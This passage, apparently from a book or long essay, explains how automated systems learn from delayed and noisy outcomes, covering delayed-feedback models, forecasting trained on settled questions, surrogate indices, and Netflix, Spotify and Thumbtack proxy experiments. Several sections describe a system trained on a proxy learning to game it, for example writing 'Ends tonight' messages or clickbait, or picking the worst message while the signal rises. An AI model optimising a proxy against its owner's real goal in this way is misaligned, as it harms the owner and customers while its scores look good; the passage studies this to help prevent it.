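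High prices give a reviewer less evidence to find, because a price of \$2.15 contains no false statement and the system may not have sent anyone a message. The reviewer would have to compare margins across markets, as Assad and colleagues did, and ask why they rose only where the competitor had also bought software. A single shop lacks the data for that comparison and has little reason to make it, since the shop keeps the extra profit. A competition authority has more reason to make it, and in Germany the price records already exist.

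## How can a system learn from outcomes that arrive late?

When German petrol stations adopted pricing software, their margins took about a year to rise. An owner who judged the software after a month would have seen almost no change. The outcomes of loans and subscriptions also arrive late, and an automated system makes thousands of further decisions before anyone knows how the first ones turned out. Its owner can wait for the outcomes, estimate how many are still to come, or predict them from earlier signals.

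### Waiting for the outcome

When a criminal pays with a stolen card, the cardholder may not notice for weeks. The bank then takes the money back from the shop, which is called a chargeback. Suppose an online shop trains its payment system only on payments at least 60 days old, because nearly every fraud has been discovered by then. If a new kind of fraud starts on 1 March and costs the shop \$5,000 a day, the first examples enter the training data on 30 April, after \$300,000 of losses. The system may then be learning to stop a fraud that criminals no longer use.

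Lenders can wait years to learn whether a loan will be repaid. A lender that trains on completed three-year loans is learning from people who applied at least three years ago, perhaps when interest rates were lower and jobs more secure. The delay does little harm if the same facts about a borrower still predict default, but the lender needs more recent outcomes to check whether they do.

Adding the recent loans that have already finished makes things worse. A three-year loan made last year has a final result only if the borrower defaulted or repaid early, so these finished loans include far too many defaults. Yang, Zhan and Li (2020) describe a similar dilemma in advertising. Companies retrain their models often to keep up with what users want, but purchases usually come some time after the click, so the newest data are missing the most purchases.

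### Training on outcomes that are already known

An owner can avoid some of the waiting by going back to a past date, giving the system only what people knew then, and scoring its answer against what happened next. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a language model this way on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model answered with a probability $p$ that the event would happen, and its reward was

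$$R = -(p - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the true chance is $q$, the expected penalty is smallest at $p = q$, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence.

The researchers later added about 100,000 automatically generated questions and tested the models on 1,265 questions from Polymarket. Their best system combined seven forecasts and had an average penalty, or Brier score, of 0.190. The model had scored 0.215 before training, and OpenAI's o1, a much larger model from the same period, scored 0.202. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Polymarket's betting prices scored 0.151, better than every model.

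These scores are valid only if the model couldn't see the answers. Search tools sometimes give an article the wrong date, so Turtel and colleagues had another model look for headlines containing information from after the forecast date, and dropped the affected questions from the test. They also made sure every test forecast was dated after the last training question was settled.

Answers can leak through the choice of questions too. "Will the minister resign before 2030?" can be settled today only if the minister has already resigned. A test of settled questions would therefore reward a model for always answering yes to such questions, just as a lender that learned from last year's finished loans would come to expect defaults. The researchers kept only test questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They trained the model on questions in date order and used each question only once,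 because repeated passes led the model to memorise what had happened.

A language model may also remember an event from its original training data. To avoid this, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a newer model only on events settled after that data ended. A separate model, which never saw the forecasts, read later news and recorded the results. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the trained model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, while a model seven times larger scored 0.211. Most of the researchers on both studies work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose framework generated many of the training questions.

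Gaming is difficult in this set-up because the forecaster can't change the event or the record of it. A lender could use the same method if it had kept each application as it looked at the time. A credit file downloaded today may already show the default, which would give the forecaster the answer.

The method has two weaknesses for a lender. It makes old outcomes easy to use, but loans from the last few months have no outcome yet, so the data doesn't reflect recent changes in the economy. Also, unlike election forecasts, which don't affect the election, a lender's decisions determine which loans exist, so its records don't show how the people it turned down would have repaid. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains models on a live stream of unsettled questions. The answers can't leak because nobody knows them yet, but the owner is back to waiting for each event.

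### Allowing for purchases still to come

An advertising company can't rely on old data when its adverts and customers change every week, but its recent data is incomplete. A purchase can follow an advert by up to a month, according to Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), so a recent customer who hasn't bought anything yet may still buy. Chapelle therefore estimated the delay along with the chance of a purchase.

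Let $p$ be the chance that a customer ever buys, and suppose that the delay of those who do follows an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda$, which makes the average delay $1/\lambda$. After an elapsed time $e$, the chance of having seen no purchase is

$$1 - p + p\exp(-\lambda e)$$

The first part, $1 - p$, covers customers who will never buy, and the second covers those who will buy later. If 10% of the online shop's customers eventually buy after an email, with an average delay of 7 days, the chance that a customer has not bought after 2 days is $0.9 + 0.1\exp(-2/7) \approx 0.975$. By then the shop has seen about 2.5% of its customers buy, a quarter of the eventual 10%.

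| Days since the email | Customers who have bought | Chance that a customer who hasn't bought will still buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| 7 | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| 14 | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 9.9% | 0.2% |

If the shop counts everyone who hasn't bought yet as a failure, it will underrate its newest messages and favour those that bring in quick purchases. Suppose the subject line "Ends tonight" persuades only 6% of customers, but they buy after an average of one day. After two days, 5.2% of the customers who received it have bought, twice as many as for the message that will eventually persuade 10%. A system trained on two-day results would learn to write "Ends tonight", even though every purchase in the record is real.

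Chapelle's method fits a model of $p$ and a model of $\lambda$ together, both based on what the company knows about the user and the advert. A purchase after $d$ days contributes $p\lambda\exp(-\lambda d)$ to the likelihood, and a customer who hasn't bought contributes the expression above. Someone who hasn't bought after two days therefore counts only weakly as a failure, while someone who hasn't bought after a month counts almost fully as one. After fitting, the company keeps the model of $p$ and discards the model of the delay, according to *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019).

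Early on, it is hard to tell a low chance of purchase from a long delay. A purchase rate of 2.5% after two days fits the shop's example, but it would also fit 2.9% of customers buying with an average delay of one day. Only the timing of the purchases so far would distinguish the two cases: 73% would fall on the first day with the short delay, compared with 54% with the long one. A dozen purchases would be too few to show that difference.

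Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, ran into this problem with two months of clicks from Criteo, an advertising company. Chapelle's method often failed to converge, especially in the first two weeks, when there were few purchases relative to the number of quantities it had to estimate. It also took about 2,500 seconds to run, while their alternative took about 120 seconds and gave better predictions. The alternative adjusts the uncorrected purchase rate for the share of purchases that should have arrived by then. In the shop's example, about a quarter should have arrived after two days, so an uncorrected purchase rate of 2.5% becomes 10%.

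Both methods assume that a purchase is final, which is false for a shop that accepts returns. They also assume that a customer's chance of buying doesn't change over time, even though changing conditions were the reason for not waiting for late outcomes.

A further assumption, that delays follow an exponential curve, is often a poor one. About 60% of the purchases in Criteo's data came within a day, while others took up to 30 days. An exponential curve that matched the 60% figure would predict almost no purchases after two weeks. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) replaced the exponential with a flexible curve learned from the data, which predicted purchases better on a real dataset. In *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021) add that delays differ between advertisers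 and change over time, and that one click can lead to several purchases.

### Updating the prediction every day

Chapelle's method uses only whether a purchase has happened yet, but many outcomes provide more information as they develop. For example, Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to over the next 60 days, and it can see each day whether they came back.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) used these daily records in a bandit, an algorithm that learns which option is best while choosing between them. Data from past podcasts showed how listening on each day correlates with listening on later days. For a new podcast, the algorithm starts with the average for past podcasts, then updates its estimate and its measure of uncertainty each day. An earlier paper, *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017), had adapted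 Chapelle's approach to bandits.

The first test simulated recommendations using real listening records for 200 podcasts. One algorithm judged podcasts by whether people returned the day after discovering them and never learned to choose well. Another waited for the full 60 days of results and did about as badly until day 60, when it began to improve. A third algorithm, which updated daily, did only slightly worse than an imaginary one that knew each listener's 60-day result immediately. When new podcasts kept replacing old ones, the algorithm that waited did as badly as the one that used next-day returns, or slightly worse, because podcasts left the list at about the time their 60-day results arrived.

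The daily updates worked only because the algorithm already had information about how past podcasts had developed. When the researchers removed that information, it did about as badly as the algorithm that waited for the final outcomes.

Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test. The existing system learned only from people who had discovered a podcast at least 60 days earlier, and it gave every newer podcast the same default rating. The new system also learned from records covering less than 60 days. With the new system, each recommendation of a recently released podcast led to over 50% more days of listening in the following 60 days. Across all podcasts the gain was 7%, but slightly fewer people tried the podcasts they were shown, so a comparison based on first listens would have favored the existing system.

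### Predicting the outcome from a surrogate

An early measurement that an owner uses to predict the effect of a decision on a later outcome is a surrogate. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice gave a strict condition for using one in medical trials. Write $A$ for the treatment a person gets, $S$ for the early measurements, $X$ for what was known about the person beforehand and $Y$ for the final outcome. The condition is

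$$A \perp Y \mid S, X$$

This means that once you know the early measurements, knowing which treatment the person got doesn't help you predict the outcome any better. The treatment must affect the outcome only through $S$. For the shop, two similar customers who both bought within a week must have the same expected profit for the year, even if only one of them had a discount. This is doubtful if customers who get a discount learn to wait for the next one.

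A single measurement rarely meets the condition, so the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed combining many into a surrogate index. First the owner uses old records to predict the long-run outcome from the early measurements:

$$\mu(s, x) = E[Y \mid S = s,\ X = x]$$

Then the owner runs a short experiment, calculates $\mu$ for everyone in it, and compares the averages:

$$\hat\tau = E[\mu(S,X) \mid A = 1] - E[\mu(S,X) \mid A = 0]$$

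*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind this calculation. The experiment must assign the treatment as good as randomly, which an A/B test ensures. Prentice's condition must hold. The early measurements must also predict the outcome equally well in the old records and in the new experiment, an assumption called comparability.

Suppose a shop's records show that customers who buy within a week of an email bring in \$40 of profit over the year, and the rest bring in \$10. A new discount message raises the share who buy within a week from 10% to 12%, so the index predicts a gain of $0.02 \times 30 = 0.60$ dollars per customer. But if buyers who got the new message bring in only \$30 each, because they paid less and now wait for more discounts, average profit per customer falls by \$0.60, from \$13.00 to \$12.40, instead of rising by that amount.

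The *Boston Globe* study is a favourable case for the index. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* reports that, once the first month had passed, the index and actual revenue over 18 months gave indistinguishable estimates of the discounts' effect. Choosing discounts using only one to six months of revenue, without the index, did not detectably improve on the newspaper's existing practice.

Old records can mislead even when the treatment affects the final outcome only through the early measurements. People with more free time watch more this week and also keep their subscription next year, so the correlation between weekly viewing and retention is stronger than the effect of viewing on retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that an index built on such records exaggerates what a product change will achieve.

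The same paper describes how the error can become a surrogate paradox, where a change raises the surrogate but lowers the outcome. For example, a streaming service might have 900 loyal subscribers and 100 who are thinking of leaving. A new home page leads the loyal subscribers to watch two more hours a week, but they would have stayed anyway. The others watch half an hour less, and 40 of them cancel instead of 30. Average viewing rises by 1.75 hours a week, even though the service loses ten more subscribers.

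### How often do short and long tests disagree?

Netflix has published one of the largest comparisons of early predictions with later results. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 A/B tests of Netflix's recommendation algorithms, covering 1,098 new versions. They predicted each version's effect over 63 days from the first 14 days of the same measurement, then checked the prediction against the full 63 days.

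The two readings led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but about 79% of the 63-day readings were not statistically significant. Someone who called every version "not significant" without looking at any data would therefore have been right that often. Some agreement is also built in, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average.

The figures for launch decisions are more informative. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the 14-day prediction, 79% also showed a significant gain over 63 days, and none turned out significantly harmful. These launches would have included 65% of all the versions that showed a significant gain over 63 days. Zhang and colleagues argue that the missed gains matter little, because shorter tests would let Netflix run more of them. Netflix would need about 1.5 times as many tests to find as many winners, and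 cutting tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. This argument is persuasive if Netflix has enough good ideas to test. However, the 63-day result is itself only a surrogate for whether people keep their subscription for years.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought effects rarely change sign between a short test and a long one. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the measure the company cares about. Changes in size are more common. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily use rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. On Pandora, an internet radio service, the effects of changing the number of adverts could more than double between two months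 and a year.

The participants said changes of sign are more likely with content quality, pricing, and games that push players hard to spend money. Several companies have published cases on content quality.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group | Higher activity on most measures after a month, with about 0.4% more items viewed | Lower activity after two years |
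| Facebook sent only the notifications it judged relevant | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |

In the first case, a system scored on a month of activity would have learned to show clickbait, and in the other two it would have undone a change that worked. Microsoft saw something similar when it deliberately made Bing's results less relevant. People put more effort into refining their searches and gradually came back less often.

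Nobody yet knows how rare these reversals are. Sigerson and colleagues note that public evidence is scarce and unrepresentative, since companies stop bad changes early and keep only the most important tests running for months. Reversals are probably overrepresented in published reports, because surprising results are more interesting. But large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, so even if only one in a hundred reverses, more than a hundred decisions a year would be based on an estimated effect with the wrong sign.

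The workshop's participants were more sceptical of indices built from ordinary records. In a 21-month experiment on Pandora, researchers varied the number of adverts at random and checked whether standard statistical methods could have found the effect from records alone. The methods' estimates were often wrong and sometimes had the wrong sign. The participants preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments by relating each change's early effect to its later effect.

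If chance puts more enthusiastic users in one group of an experiment, that group's early and late results both look better. Across past experiments, the early and late measures can therefore appear to move together even when none of the changes tested had any effect. An analyst can avoid this by splitting each experiment's users in two and measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

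### A signal that ranked messages backwards

Researchers at Thumbtack, an online marketplace for local services, found a possible surrogate paradox in a system that chose between five push notifications (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026, *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*). The system learned from a same-day signal because the conversions it was meant to increase took up to 30 days to come in. The signal looked like a sensible choice because users who gave it were also more likely to convert.

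But the system was choosing messages, not users, and the messages with the highest same-day scores tended to have the lowest conversion rates. The rank correlation was −0.80, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. With only five messages, the interval around that figure is wide, and two random rankings would correlate at −0.80 or lower about once in 15 tries. The researchers treat the result as a warning rather than proof.

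To test whether their check would catch a real reversal, the researchers simulated five messages with known conversion rates and gave the early signal a bonus that was largest for the worst message. The signal's correlation with conversion was still +0.77 across users, but it was −1.0 across messages. A system that maximised the signal picked the worst message and got 50% fewer conversions than choosing at random. When the researchers gave the largest bonus to the best message instead, the system picked the right message, yet the correlation across users was almost the same, at +0.80. The correlation across users therefore could not be used to tell a harmful signal from a useful one.

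The simulation contained the paradox by design, so it can't show how common the problem is. Lee and colleagues also produced the paradox with public data on forest types, where the true answers are known. They trained a classifier, used its confidence as the early signal, and gave extra weight to rare types, which is a routine adjustment. With enough extra weight, choosing the type with the highest confidence was 27% less accurate than always naming the most common type, even though the correlation across individual cases was still positive.

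A later test at the company used a different reward, chosen with the help of these checks. Data from its random portion again suggested that a one-day signal would have promoted messages with middling or poor results after 25 days. But the new system brought no overall gain in business, which the researchers attributed to the messages being too similar for the choice between them to matter. They didn't run the decisive test, which would have randomly assigned users to systems trained on the old and new rewards.

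### Does a surrogate survive being optimised?

The Netflix tests show how well a 14-day reading works for evaluating changes that engineers had already proposed. A system trained to raise that reading will produce different changes, selected for their effect on it. One participant in the workshop gave the example of a platform where, in past experiments, engagement after 7 days may have correlated with engagement after 60. If the platform then sends everyone a notification every seven days, 7-day engagement rises and the correlation no longer holds.

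Both main assumptions can fail. Prentice's condition has to hold for each new treatment, and every message the shop's system writes is a new treatment. Old discount messages may have affected profit only through early purchases, but an "Ends tonight" message may also affect it by making customers distrust the shop. Comparability fails when the same early measurements start to have different causes. A customer who opens the shop's app because of a notification isn't much like last year's customer who opened it unprompted.

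Some surrogates have remained useful when systems optimised for them. Spotify ranked podcasts by a prediction of long-term listening, and actual listening over 60 days went up. The *Boston Globe* chose discounts with an index and did better than before, although Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison with a policy based on true long-term results had little statistical power. In both cases the system chose from options that other people had made. Spotify's algorithm couldn't rewrite a podcast to bring listeners back on day three, but podcast makers who learn that Spotify counts the days on which people listen could split one long episode into five short ones.

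A system that writes its own messages has far more options, so a surrogate that predicted well last year is less trustworthy once the system has trained on it. The owner can test the surrogate by keeping a random group of customers on the old system for the full period. Suppose the surrogate predicts that a year of updates has added \$6 of profit per customer, but customers on the new system are worth only \$2 more than those on the old one, a third of the predicted gain. Some of the shortfall may be due to luck in the short tests, which the owner can check by repeating them. If the early gains hold up and the profit still doesn't appear, the surrogate no longer predicts profit reliably.

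The comparison can't show which update caused the trouble, because the new system changed many times during the year. Testing each update for a year would be far too slow for a shop that makes one every month. The shop could reserve long tests for the kinds of change where reversals are most common, such as higher prices, more pressure to spend or lower standards for what the messages claim. It could also rebuild the index using data from customers who received the newer messages.

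## How much data does a noisy outcome need?

Even after waiting a year for the profit figures, the online shop may be unable to tell how an email affected them. Whether a customer opens an email depends largely on the subject line and on how busy they are that morning. What they spend over the next year also depends on whether they lose a job, move house or find a cheaper shop. These influences add variation unrelated to the email, and if they are independent, their variances add up. The email's effect also weakens at each step, because only some of the extra people who open it will click, and only some of those will buy.

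*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) shows how much noisier sales can be over a longer campaign. One large retailer's sales per customer had a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of \$94 during a two-week advertising campaign and \$490 during another that lasted more than three months. An advert that added \$1 per customer would be harder to detect in the longer campaign because the noise was about five times as large.

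### The sample-size rule

Suppose the shop sends its old message to $n$ customers and a new one to another $n$. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the outcome across customers and $\delta$ the true difference the shop hopes to detect. Chance typically shifts the difference between the two group averages by its standard error, $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$.

By convention, the shop calls a result significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time when the messages are equally good. To pass that threshold in 80% of tests, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all. Setting $\delta = 2.8\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

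$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

For a yes-or-no outcome that happens at rate $p$, the variance $\sigma^2$ is $p(1-p)$. The table shows how many customers the shop needs to detect a 1% relative rise in each signal. The last row assumes that the standard deviation of profit is ten times its average, a ratio typical of the sales in Lewis and Rao's data.

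| Signal | Average | Standard deviation | A 1% relative rise | Customers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 20% | 0.40 | 0.2 percentage points | 640,000 |
| Purchase within a week | 2% | 0.14 | 0.02 percentage points | 7.8 million |
| Profit over the year | \$13 | \$130 | \$0.13 | 16 million |

Few shops have 32 million customers to put in a test, but because the rule squares the effect, larger effects take far fewer customers to detect. With 640,000 customers per group, the shop could detect a 5% rise in profit. If it wants to judge by profit, it does better to test a bold change than a reworded subject line. The squaring also means that a shop needs more customers if it waits longer. By this rule, the retailer would need about 142,000 customers per group to detect a \$1 gain over two weeks, and about 3.8 million over the longer campaign.

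### Twenty-five advertising experiments

Lewis and Rao analysed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms advertised on Yahoo and withheld the adverts from randomly chosen people. The campaigns cost \$2.8 million altogether, and the median campaign reached over a million people. The researchers could link adverts to individual purchases, including those in physical stores, so they didn't have to rely on clicks.

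Their representative retail campaign cost \$0.14 per person, and the retailer kept half of each dollar of sales as gross profit. To earn a 25% return on the advertising, it needed an extra \$0.35 of sales per person. Average sales were \$7 per person, with a standard deviation of \$75.

The rule above gives about 735,000 people per group to distinguish that campaign from one that did nothing. But the retailer also wants to know whether the campaign was worth the money. It would have broken even at \$0.28 of extra sales, so the retailer has to detect a difference of 7 cents. That takes over 18 million people per group, 25 times as many.

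Ten of the 25 advertising experiments were large enough to detect reliably whether a break-even campaign had any effect on customers. Only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and the most precise would have needed to be seven times larger to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even. In the published version of the study, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return was over 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a campaign with an estimated return of 25% might have lost 25% of its cost or earned 75%.

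These were large, established firms, and Lewis and Rao caution that the results may not apply to small firms or new products. Spending more per person also made the estimates more precise. One retailer raised its spending from \$0.11 to \$0.39 per person between campaigns, and the standard error of its estimated return fell from 57 to 15 percentage points. Still, many firms seem to advertise without good evidence of what they gain. Lewis and Rao found that similar firms in the same industry spent vastly different amounts, as one would expect if firms could not learn enough from their profits to correct their mistakes.

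### What noise does to learning

A small test can correctly detect an effect and still exaggerate its size. If the representative campaign had included only 100,000 people per group, its standard error would have been about \$0.34. Lewis and Rao calculate that such a test would miss the campaign's effect 74% of the time at a one-sided 5% threshold. The measured gain would have to be at least \$0.55 to pass that threshold, well above the true \$0.35. Any test that passed would therefore show a return of nearly 100% or more, when the true return was 25%.

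A system trained on profit makes the same mistake in smaller steps. If it happens to send short emails to customers who later get a pay rise and spend more, training makes short emails more frequent. With enough customers, these coincidences cancel out, but with few, the system learns behaviors that don't affect profit or that reduce it.

Noise also makes risky choices look good. Suppose the shop tests ten messages that are equally profitable on average, but profits from five of them vary far more than the rest. The message with the highest measured profit will usually be one of those five. A launch threshold can make this worse. One offer might reliably add \$1 per customer, while another adds \$5 or loses \$4 with equal probability, depending on whether a competitor matches it. The second is worth \$0.50 on average, but a shop that launches only offers that add more than \$3 in a test would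 launch it half the time and never launch the first.

Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, study a worker who can freely add this kind of gamble to their output. They show that the employer should design pay so that the worker gains nothing by gambling. If the worker doesn't mind risk and can't be made to cover losses, pay should rise in a straight line with output. The shop can apply the same principle by scoring its system on average profit, including losses, instead of on how many messages beat a target.

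A single score at the end of a long task gives little information about each step. Suppose a sales conversation contains 50 messages, and each adds an equal and independent amount of random variation to the final result. The result then has 50 times the variance of a score for one message. Because the required sample size is proportional to variance, learning whether a particular message helped takes 50 times as many conversations as it would if that message were scored separately.

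### When a slightly wrong signal is better

A precise proxy that points slightly the wrong way can be more useful than an outcome that points the right way but is barely visible. Let $\tau$ be a new message's true effect on profit per customer, and let $m$ be an estimate of it. If the estimate is wrong by $b$ on average, so that $E[m] = \tau + b$, its mean squared error is

$$E[(m-\tau)^2] = E[(m - E[m] + b)^2] = b^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m)$$

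The cross term disappears because $m - E[m]$ averages to zero. The first part, the squared bias, measures distortion. The second part measures noise, and it is the only part that shrinks with more customers.

Suppose the shop tests the message on 100,000 customers per group. Measuring a year's profit directly gives an unbiased estimate of the effect, with a standard error of \$0.58. The shop could instead count purchases within a week and credit each with \$30 of profit. That estimate has a standard error of only \$0.02. But suppose it overstates the true effect by \$0.30, because the message makes some customers wait for the next discount. Its typical error is then about \$0.30, roughly half that of the direct measurement. Measuring profit directly becomes more accurate only above about 375,000 customers per group.

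This comparison overstates the proxy's value if the shop makes many decisions. Errors due to luck partly cancel across fifty launches, but a proxy that always scores discounts too highly will keep biasing the shop's choices towards them. Training on the proxy can also increase the bias, so a distorted measure is easier to justify for an occasional choice between two finished messages than as a training signal.

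For employees, this is Baker's trade-off between distortion and risk, and noise is costly because people dislike an uncertain income. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the best strength of incentive when a measure is noisy but undistorted:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2 c''}$$

Here $\alpha^*$ is the share of measured output paid to the worker, $r$ is how much the worker dislikes risk, and $c''$ is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. When the worker dislikes risk, more noise means weaker incentives. Software doesn't dislike risk, so $r$ is zero and the formula gives full-strength incentives however noisy the measure is. The owner doesn't have to pay higher wages because of the noise, but does need more customers and more time to gather enough data.

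### Using the proxy and the outcome together

The shop doesn't have to choose a single signal. Holmström's informativeness principle holds that an additional signal $y$ is valuable if and only if it carries information about what the worker did beyond what the existing signal $x$ already provides. It has no value if the probabilities of the signals, given the worker's effort $e$, can be written as

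$$f(x, y \mid e) = g(x \mid e)\,h(y \mid x)$$

because $e$ then affects $y$ only through $x$.

Holmström illustrates this with burglary insurance. Suppose locking the door makes a break-in less likely but doesn't affect how much a burglar takes. A break-in is then evidence that the customer was careless, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence, so the insurer should charge a fixed deductible for any break-in and cover the rest. By the same logic, noise alone is no reason to discard a signal. Profit may deserve only a small weight in a short test, but it deserves some if it provides information that clicks don't.

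The principle comes from a model in which the worker chooses only how hard to work. Holmström points out that when the worker can also choose what to work on, even a perfectly accurate measure may deserve little or no weight. Employees tend to like being judged on costs, which they can control, but cutting costs may not create value. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, note that more precision also changes how hard people work, as well as what they earn. If a worker needs both effort and luck to reach a bonus target, they may have no reason to try once the luck is removed.

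A signal can also help by providing information about luck. Pre-experiment data does this. A customer who spent heavily last year will probably spend heavily this year whichever email they receive, so the shop can subtract the predictable part of each customer's spending before comparing groups. If past and present spending have a correlation of $\rho$, the remaining variance is

$$\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$$

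If customers' earlier and later spending have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for earlier spending roughly halves the number of customers the shop needs. The adjustment adds no distortion, because an email can't change what someone spent before receiving it, so the shop should try it before considering a proxy. But it may not be enough. Lewis and Rao adjusted for earlier sales in many of their experiments, and most of their estimates were still too imprecise to guide advertising spending.

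### How Netflix chooses a decision rule

Large companies can use their records of many past tests to find out how much weight a proxy deserves. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) did this at Netflix in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*. A decision rule is a fixed procedure for choosing what to launch based on a test's results, such as launching the version with the largest significant gain in a chosen proxy. The researchers judged each rule by its cumulative return, which is the total effect it would have had on Netflix's north-star metric (the long-run outcome a business treats as its main aim) if the company had used it for every test.

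Applying a rule to old tests and adding up the winners' measured gains overstates the rule's return, because lucky versions win more often. Adding more tests doesn't help, since luck affects which version wins in each one. The error can also make a bad proxy look better, because a chance surplus of enthusiastic users in one group raises both its clicks and its retention.

Chou and colleagues therefore divided the users in each test into several parts. They picked the winner using all the parts but one, measured its gain in the remaining part, and repeated this until every part had been used for measurement. This slightly underestimates the return, because the rule has less data for picking winners, but it avoids measuring a version's gain on the same users who helped it win.

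They applied the method to 123 A/B tests of changes meant to increase engagement. The existing rule was to launch the version with the highest significant gain in an old proxy. An alternative was to launch the version with the highest gain in a new proxy, provided that either proxy showed a significant improvement. The alternative had a 33% higher estimated cumulative return, and Netflix adopted it.

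The evidence for that figure is moderate. Its p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, so a difference that large wouldn't be very surprising if the two rules were equally good. The researchers also tried several other combinations, and choosing a favourable one can bring back some of the luck that their method removes. Adopting the new rule was still reasonable, because switching had little downside and the evidence for the old rule was no better.

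### Blending a proxy with the north star

Netflix can often see both a proxy and its north star at the end of a test. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes deciding by a weighted average of the two estimated effects:

$$\hat Z = a\hat P + (1-a)\hat Y$$

where $\hat P$ is the estimated effect on the proxy, $\hat Y$ is the estimated effect on the north star, and $a$ is between 0 and 1. For sufficiently large tests, the best weights are approximately proportional to

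$$\left(\Sigma + (1+z^2)\frac{2\Omega}{n}\right)^{-1}\Gamma$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how the true effects on the two metrics vary across past tests, $\Omega$ describes the noise among users, and $\Gamma$ describes how closely each metric's true effects vary with the north star's. The significance threshold is $z$, and $n$ is the number of users per group. As $n$ grows, the noise term shrinks towards zero and all the weight moves to the north star.

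Chou tried this on 15 Netflix tests, which included a total of 50 new versions. The proxy was clicks and the north star was plays. About 60% of the versions had a significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays. With fewer than about 2 million users per group, the best blend of the two metrics put no weight on plays. At the median size of about 5 million, it put 52% of the weight on clicks and 48% on plays, and at 25 million it put about 90% on plays.

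The blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every test size in the data. Clicks alone also beat plays alone at every size, even with 25 million users per group, so noise was a bigger problem than distortion in this programme. Chou calculated these returns from a model fitted to the same kind of past tests, and hasn't shown that Netflix gained as much from using the blend. The weights are also reliable only if future changes resemble past ones, so they could be badly wrong for a system that has learned to write clickbait.

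Relying on a proxy can be riskier in a larger test. Chou simulated changes that had no effect on the north star and found that a rule based only on the proxy launched them more often as the test grew. Some changes raise clicks without raising plays, and a larger test is more likely to detect the extra clicks, so the rule launches more of these changes. Chou concludes that a company with a good proxy should run many small tests, while one with a poor proxy should run fewer, larger tests and rely more on the north star.

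### Choosing a proxy from noisy records

Before blending anything, a company has to pick a proxy, usually by checking which candidate's effects matched the north star's across past tests. Because it measures both on the same customers, luck affects both. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, writes the observed relationship between a proxy's estimated effects and the north star's as

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\tau^x, \hat\tau^y) = \Sigma_{12} + \Omega_{12}$$

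where $\Sigma_{12}$ is the covariance of the true effects and $\Omega_{12}$ is the covariance of the errors. Researchers at several large companies have developed ways to remove $\Omega_{12}$. Provenzano, who works at the online retailer Zalando, found that removing it can lead a company to choose a worse proxy.

In his example, proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the north star and proxy B has 0.8. A is also more closely tied to the north star among individual customers, so its error covariance is 1.0, compared with 0.4 for B. The observed values are therefore 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the errors exactly leaves the correct values, but it shrinks the gap to 0.2 because the bias had favored the better proxy. The uncertainty from having a limited number of past tests stays the same, so the company would need sixteen times as many tests to rank the two proxies equally reliably.

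Zalando's records covered 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies. Only about a tenth of the variation in the north star's measured effects was real. In simulations based on these records, the uncorrected method put two proxies in the right order 81.7% of the time. A mild correction that left $\Omega_{12}$ in place raised this to 85.4%, while the most aggressive correction lowered it to 64.3%. The methods fell in nearly the same order when tested on real experiments that had not been used to rank the proxies, although none of the individual differences was statistically significant.

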